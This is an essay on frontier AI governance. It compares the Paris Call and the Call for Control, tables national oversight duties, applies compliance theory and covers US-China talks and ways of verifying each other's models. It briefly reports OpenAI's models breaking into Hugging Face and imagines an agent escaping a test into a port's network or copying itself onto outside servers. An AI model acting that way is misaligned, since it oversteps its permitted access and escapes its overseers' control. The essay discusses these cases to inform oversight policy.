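| Publishing a safety framework | Companies should develop transparent safety protocols | Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Testing before release | Mandatory | A common evaluation framework, with no explicit duty to test before release |
| Outside evaluation | Independent, with sufficient access | Developers support it where appropriate and proportionate |
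| Reporting serious incidents | Shared reporting | Shared classification and warnings; a mechanism to be explored |
| Stopping at agreed risk limits | States meet when a model crosses a threshold | Developers build the means to shut models down; no trigger |

The Call for Control is stronger than the Paris Call on testing and outside evaluation, but it was also easier to write because the leaders were describing other people's duties. Companies were present, at least by video link, when governments settled the Paris text, and the phrases that weaken it most are in the passages on what developers must do. CeSIA's objection therefore applies to the Call for Control because no one promised to meet its demands, and to the Paris Call because its promises are easy to meet.

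Macron presented the result more generously. About fifty people took part in the meeting, in Paris or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. In a post that Stanciuc reproduces, Macron wrote that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and greater responsibility for developers. However, at least one government in the meeting didn't sign, and the text falls short of "independent and public" evaluation because it lets developers decide when outside evaluation is appropriate.

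Stubb and Støre argued that the Call for Control was urgent and needed the support of many countries. Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice. Støre said AI could strengthen economies and public services, but that the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that lets people stay in control. The Call itself contains no request about pace. In their announcement, they also cited the UN secretary-general's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks to humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises.

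There is a reasonable defence of the weak wording. Støre and Stubb assembled leaders from 20 countries within weeks of the insiders' warnings, in time for the UN's busiest diplomatic week of the year. They could hardly have negotiated binding limits in that time, and a stricter text would have lost some of the signatures. Middle-sized countries also have few other ways to put pressure on companies based elsewhere. SaferAI, a French group that rates companies' safety practices, and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, both supported the Paris Call. People who want much stricter rules evidently disagree about whether a text like this helps.

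Their defence is strongest if firmer measures follow soon. CeSIA worries that a declaration can take the place of a law, because it lets a government show that it has responded. Neither declaration includes anything to prevent this. A deadline for the repository or a date for reviewing progress would have been a small commitment for the signatories, and would have let critics tell delay from failure.

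### What has happened since

So far, the follow-up has mostly been further plans. The most detailed is Britain's plan to take international AI standards to the G20, which Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported alongside the Paris meeting. Three of the plan's four guardrails, on human control, incident reporting and independent checks, largely overlap with the Paris Call.

On 12 November Britain and Norway also pledged to work together more closely on AI, including computing power, defence, security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

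Norway may be the best place to look for domestic effects of the two declarations. Its prime minister launched the Call for Control, it signed the Paris Call, and it will have to apply the AI Act once the EEA adopts it. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that in October the government was working on a new AI safety strategy, while researchers warned about AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. The article's headline quotes the view that it is difficult to know how much to regulate a technology, a doubt many governments share. Norway doesn't have to settle that question before requiring the tests its prime minister has asked companies to accept.

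## National positions side by side, and why some pledges become law

The table shows how far each of the five oversight duties had progressed by early December 2026. New York's duties closely follow California's and take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | EU | US, federal | US, states | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Carried out voluntarily, under the code | Carried out voluntarily | In force in California | Announced | Carried out voluntarily |
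| Testing before release | In force | Carried out voluntarily | In force in California, as a duty to follow one's own framework | Enforced for content; announced for severe risks | Carried out voluntarily |
| Outside evaluation | In force as a Commission power, not yet used | Carried out voluntarily | No duty, but developers must disclose what part evaluators played | Enforced for content; carried out voluntarily for severe risks | Carried out voluntarily |
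| Reporting serious incidents | In force | No pledge in the White House accord | In force in California | In force for network and data incidents | Carried out voluntarily |
| Stopping at agreed risk limits | In force as a Commission power, not yet used | Carried out voluntarily by OpenAI | In force in California, for limits a company sets itself | Enforced for content; announced for severe risks | Announced |

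No government in the table has yet enforced a duty aimed at severe risks. Their positions are weakest on stopping, because none has written into law a capability level at which a developer must stop.

### Who oversees, which risks count, and whether rules may slow AI down

The EU gives oversight to a public regulator, wherever the developer is based. The Trump administration leaves it mostly to the companies and opposes any global body. Trump repeated this in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the state to be in charge of oversight at home and the UN to be in charge internationally. Britain wants international standards but relies on developers' promises until it gets them.

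The American and Chinese positions are closer than their speeches suggest. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits because it can regulate at home if it chooses. It also argues that China can't accept checks that let third parties see confidential model weights and training processes. Even a UN body with China's full support could therefore be unable to test a Chinese model.

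Governments agree more about which risks matter. Officials in all these places worry about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a Chinese government white paper on arms control called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". The EU's list of risks also includes harm to fundamental rights, and China's includes political content. The Trump administration talks most about people misusing models and less about models acting on their own.

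The United States has the most openly conditional position on slowing down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice-President Vance's answer when asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, because "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" This is an objection to pausing alone, and it would lose most of its force if each country could check that the other had stopped.

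No government in the table has a policy of slowing development, although the EU can keep a model off its market and China can refuse to register one. AI Safety in China reported that a senior legal scholar there went further, arguing that the central government should be able to pause the development of systems that pose existential risks.

### Do governments keep promises, or make easy ones?

Long before frontier AI, political scientists and lawyers were debating why states keep agreements. Most of their work concerns treaties, so applying it to pledges and to companies requires some care.

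Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally do what they have agreed to do, because governments negotiate agreements that suit them and officials find it easier to follow a rule than to reconsider it every time. They attributed most failures to vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that big changes take. They therefore recommended clearer rules, regular reporting and practical help, and had little confidence in sanctions.

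This explains part of the record. The ministers at Seoul never settled what a shared risk threshold would look like or who would draft it, and no thresholds appeared. Several countries that signed the Call for Control have hardly anyone qualified to test a frontier model. But it doesn't explain Britain's case. Britain has one of the best testing institutes in the world, and Labour's manifesto promise of a law for the largest developers was quite clear. France and Germany were also late in setting up regulators under the AI Act, even though both have enough civil servants.

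George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom offered a less flattering explanation in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They defined the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done otherwise. Compliance with a shallow agreement is high because states have to change little. A deep agreement gives states something to gain by cheating, so it lasts only if the punishment outweighs the gain.

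A simple inequality shows what this requires. Let *g* be what a developer gains by ignoring a duty, *p* the probability that it is caught and punished, and *L* what it then loses. Self-interest alone will keep it honest only if

*p* × *L* ≥ *g*.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would gain €200 million by skipping a safety measure. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be €600 million for this developer, enough to deter it if it sees at least a one-in-three chance of paying in full. California's maximum is $1 million for each violation, which wouldn't deter the developer even if it were sure to be caught, unless prosecutors could count a great many violations or the bad publicity would seriously hurt its business.

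The frontier AI record fits the argument of Downs and his co-authors fairly well. Governments kept their promises to hold another summit and commission a scientific report. Twelve of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul published a safety framework. Pausing at a risk limit would demand far more of a company, and four leading developers have weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own.

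OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the main evidence against them, because the largest fine the company plausibly faced was tiny. The company may have paused to protect its reputation, or perhaps its managers believed the danger was real. The inequality leaves out the second possibility, which matters when people think that breaking their promise could hurt them too.

### Why pledges start soft, and how some harden

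Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) describes legal agreements by three properties: obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision (how exactly the text specifies what they must do) and delegation (whether a third party interprets and applies it). Soft law is weak on at least one of these. The Council of Europe's convention on AI will bind its members once it is in force, but it is much less precise about what a developer should do than the Seoul company commitments, which are not legally binding.

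According to Abbott and Snidal, states choose soft law when they are unsure how a problem will develop, when a binding rule would take away too much of their sovereignty, or when they need a quick compromise between parties who want different things. All three apply to frontier AI. States prefer hard law when one of them would gain by cheating and others would struggle to notice, because a binding commitment is more believable. This also applies to frontier AI, so the need for hard law is strong, but it is unusually difficult to agree on.

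The theory explains well why the EU is different. Its member states gave up the relevant sovereignty decades ago, and they already had a Commission to apply a new law and a court to interpret it. They argued for years before passing the AI Act, but they didn't have to create new institutions. At the UN or the G20, governments would have to agree on the law and also create the institutions.

Soft law can also develop into binding law. In 1989, UN agencies set up a voluntary system under which exporters of certain hazardous chemicals sought the importing country's consent. States turned it into a binding treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, in 1998. By then, officials had run the procedure for years and knew roughly what it cost.

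No pledge on frontier AI has become a treaty in this way. So far, voluntary commitments have gained legal weight only within single jurisdictions. California made an existing company practice compulsory, while the EU wrote a statute first and then gave a voluntary code a role under it. Both changes required a legislature or regulator with power over the companies to act, which governments do not do when they only endorse a company's promise at a summit.

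Soft law sometimes leads to hard law, but Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argued in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that governments also use it to undercut binding rules they dislike. Something similar could happen in the United States if Congress overrode the state laws and left the White House accord in their place.

### Competition, lobbying and crises

Rivalry between countries is the most common explanation for weak rules. A government that restrains its own developers may only hand business or military advantage to another country. Wilkinson and colleagues think this competition has stalled talks on global governance, and that even the EU and the UK have been shifting from safety towards competitiveness.

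Competition does not decide everything, though. California passed a law even though many of the leading developers have their headquarters there, and so did South Korea, which has AI companies of its own to protect. Each law either costs companies little to comply with or carries small fines. The EU could set heavier penalties partly because most of the companies that would pay them are American. Competition therefore seems to affect how much a law demands more than whether a law exists. Britain is again the exception, with no law. It has one leading developer in London, Google DeepMind, and strongly wants to stay on good terms with Washington.

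Lobbying is harder to measure. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. They also say that the major laboratories spend more in a week than the £100 million Britain initially gave its institute over two years. A regulator with so much less money has to rely on the companies for information about what it regulates, which gives them influence even when they aren't lobbying.

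AI companies have not all lobbied for the same thing. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, whereas Anthropic endorsed its milder successor. The influence of lobbying is also hard to separate from concern about competition, because lobbyists warn ministers about being overtaken by rivals. When France and Germany tried to remove binding duties from the AI Act, they may have been trying to help Mistral or pursuing what they took to be the national interest, and they probably saw no difference between the two.

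Wilkinson and colleagues expect these obstacles to give way only in a crisis. They argue that a highly visible disaster shortens the time for decisions, weakens those who would block them, and makes doing nothing look worse than acting. Whether useful rules follow depends on how people frame the event, whether someone has recognised authority to respond, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main parties want compatible things. Opportunities close quickly as attention moves on.

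The response to Chernobyl is the clearest precedent for pledges becoming law. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on providing assistance afterwards. The accident created the political will to act, and states could move so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already issued nonbinding guidelines on both subjects, which negotiators used as a starting point.

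The paper came out in March 2026 and had an early test four months later, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was followed by two declarations, the White House accord, formal questions from the EU's AI Office and three proposals in Congress, but by early December none of the governments in the table had passed a new law in response. The incident was alarming, but it would be a stretch to call it AI's Chernobyl, because it killed nobody and officials could still treat it as a security failure at one company.

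The EU's response supports the paper's point about preparation. The AI Office could demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks because the law already gave it that power, while everyone else had to start by holding a meeting.

### What the United States and China have agreed

If rivalry is the main obstacle, the United States and China should find agreement harder than anyone. They have nevertheless met several times.

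| Date | Who met, and where | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Plan for talks between the two governments |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, New York | Discussion of a channel for AI concerns |
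| 24–26 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in major military decisions, by Bessent's account |

The Geneva meeting went badly, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites it as a reason to send technical experts along with senior officials. After the nuclear understanding that November, the US and China held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

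Downs and his co-authors would call the nuclear understanding shallow, because neither military appears to want a computer deciding whether to start a nuclear war. Neither country can check what the other has installed in its command systems. The wording also leaves a lot out, such as AI systems that inform the decision. If an AI system analyses radar data and predicts that missiles will land in nine minutes, the president still makes the decision, as agreed, but based on a warning that nobody has time to verify. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, and wants Britain, France and Russia to join.

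Bessent said in May 2026 that the new talks could start within four to eight weeks. They took about eighteen weeks, counting from the Beijing summit to his meeting with He in New York, which eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported. At the end of the Washington summit, the two governments published nearly identical sentences on what they had agreed, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the White House told reporters both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's State Council evidently did not adopt it.

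The incident channel is the most practical result. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American developer's agent escaped from a test and got into the network of a Chinese port, a quick message from Washington might prevent that mistake.

The channel would only work, however, if Washington knew about the incident. No federal law requires the developer to tell the government, and California's general deadline for reporting is 15 days. The channel also has no public rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Seven weeks later, the governments still hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in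 November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chayes and Chayes explain this case better, since both countries want the warnings but lack a definition of which incidents qualify and a duty officer to handle the alerts.

The Straits Times reported that before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would have brought the talks close to the oversight duties. After the meeting, he emphasised the military understanding instead, and neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue session due in November took place.

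In a sentence quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described the military understanding as meaning that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first description would cover a drone choosing which way to turn, while the second might cover only the start of an offensive. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed. Still, the understanding extends beyond nuclear weapons, a next step that Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had suggested.

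Competition between the two countries worsened during this period. Three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The talks continued, which suggests that the two governments can keep a narrow safety agenda separate from the trade dispute. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend deliberately keeping the two separate, with a modest exchange of technical practice that leaves out export controls.

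On the Chinese side, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, but says China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose that the two countries lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research. This would be about as deep as an agreement can get. In the inequality above, *g* would be very large, so whether the agreement held would depend mainly on *p*, the chance of catching a cheat.

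### Could each country check the other?

American, Chinese and European researchers addressed this question together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026). They turn broad goals into concrete, verifiable claims, then describe three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They stress that these methods are at different stages of maturity.

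For example, the three might be used together to help ensure that neither country releases a model able to copy itself onto outside servers. The claim to check is that the model on sale is the one given an agreed test on 3 March, and that it failed to copy itself in all 200 attempts. For oversight, testers whom both countries trust watch the test. For proof, a cryptographic record ties the test result to a digital fingerprint of the model, so the company can't quietly substitute another. For infrastructure, data centre records help show that the company wasn't training a stronger model elsewhere.

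Arms control negotiators tend to give up the parts of an agreement they can't verify. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests but left out underground ones because checking those required intrusive inspection, according to an article in War on the Rocks. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where no comparable measurement can reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers can partly trace what happens inside a model, but experts wouldn't all accept the results as conclusive.

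Inspectors would find hardware easier to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis indicating that outsiders could detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but cautions that this figure comes from a single study.

If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden facility with 10,000 chips could perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, or about 3.5 × 10²³ a day. It would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about nine and a half months. A slightly smaller site that escaped detection could therefore still train a model covered by both laws, given slightly more time. A country could also divide the work among several sites.

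The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer in a data centre can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. One such tool is confidential computing, where a chip runs a program in a sealed environment and signs a statement of what it ran, without revealing the data. Some recent Nvidia chips can do this. According to the Oxford group, the method works today on a limited scale for less sensitive calculations, but using it for the most sensitive ones would first require serious investment in data centre security.

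Others are more optimistic. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, has tried such a method with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. A Lawfare article argues that developers and institutes could already use it at scale. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes a similar case to Chinese readers in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, which describes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did.

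But the British trial involved a company and an institute that already cooperate. A similar check between the United States and China would also depend on who makes the chip. China would have to trust a signature produced by American hardware, or the United States one produced by Chinese hardware. This problem is growing, because China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy and is developing its own. Shih and colleagues are therefore right to give attention to research on checking methods that both countries could trust. If American engineers alone design the system, Chinese officials will reasonably suspect a back door.

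Shih and colleagues call for further research and testing, involving public authorities and companies, before anyone settles on particular arrangements. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the United States use the new dialogue with China for this, to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare verification measures, with national AI institutes working on the technical side. Neither government would have to accept a limit yet, which should make the work easier to start, and having it done would shorten the delay if they later wanted one.

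Several problems would remain even with perfect instruments. *How to Catch a GPU* does not settle how the two countries would check that each was enforcing the rules against its own companies. It also notes that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop an agreement before technical limits do. Nor does it specify what either government should do after catching the other in a violation.
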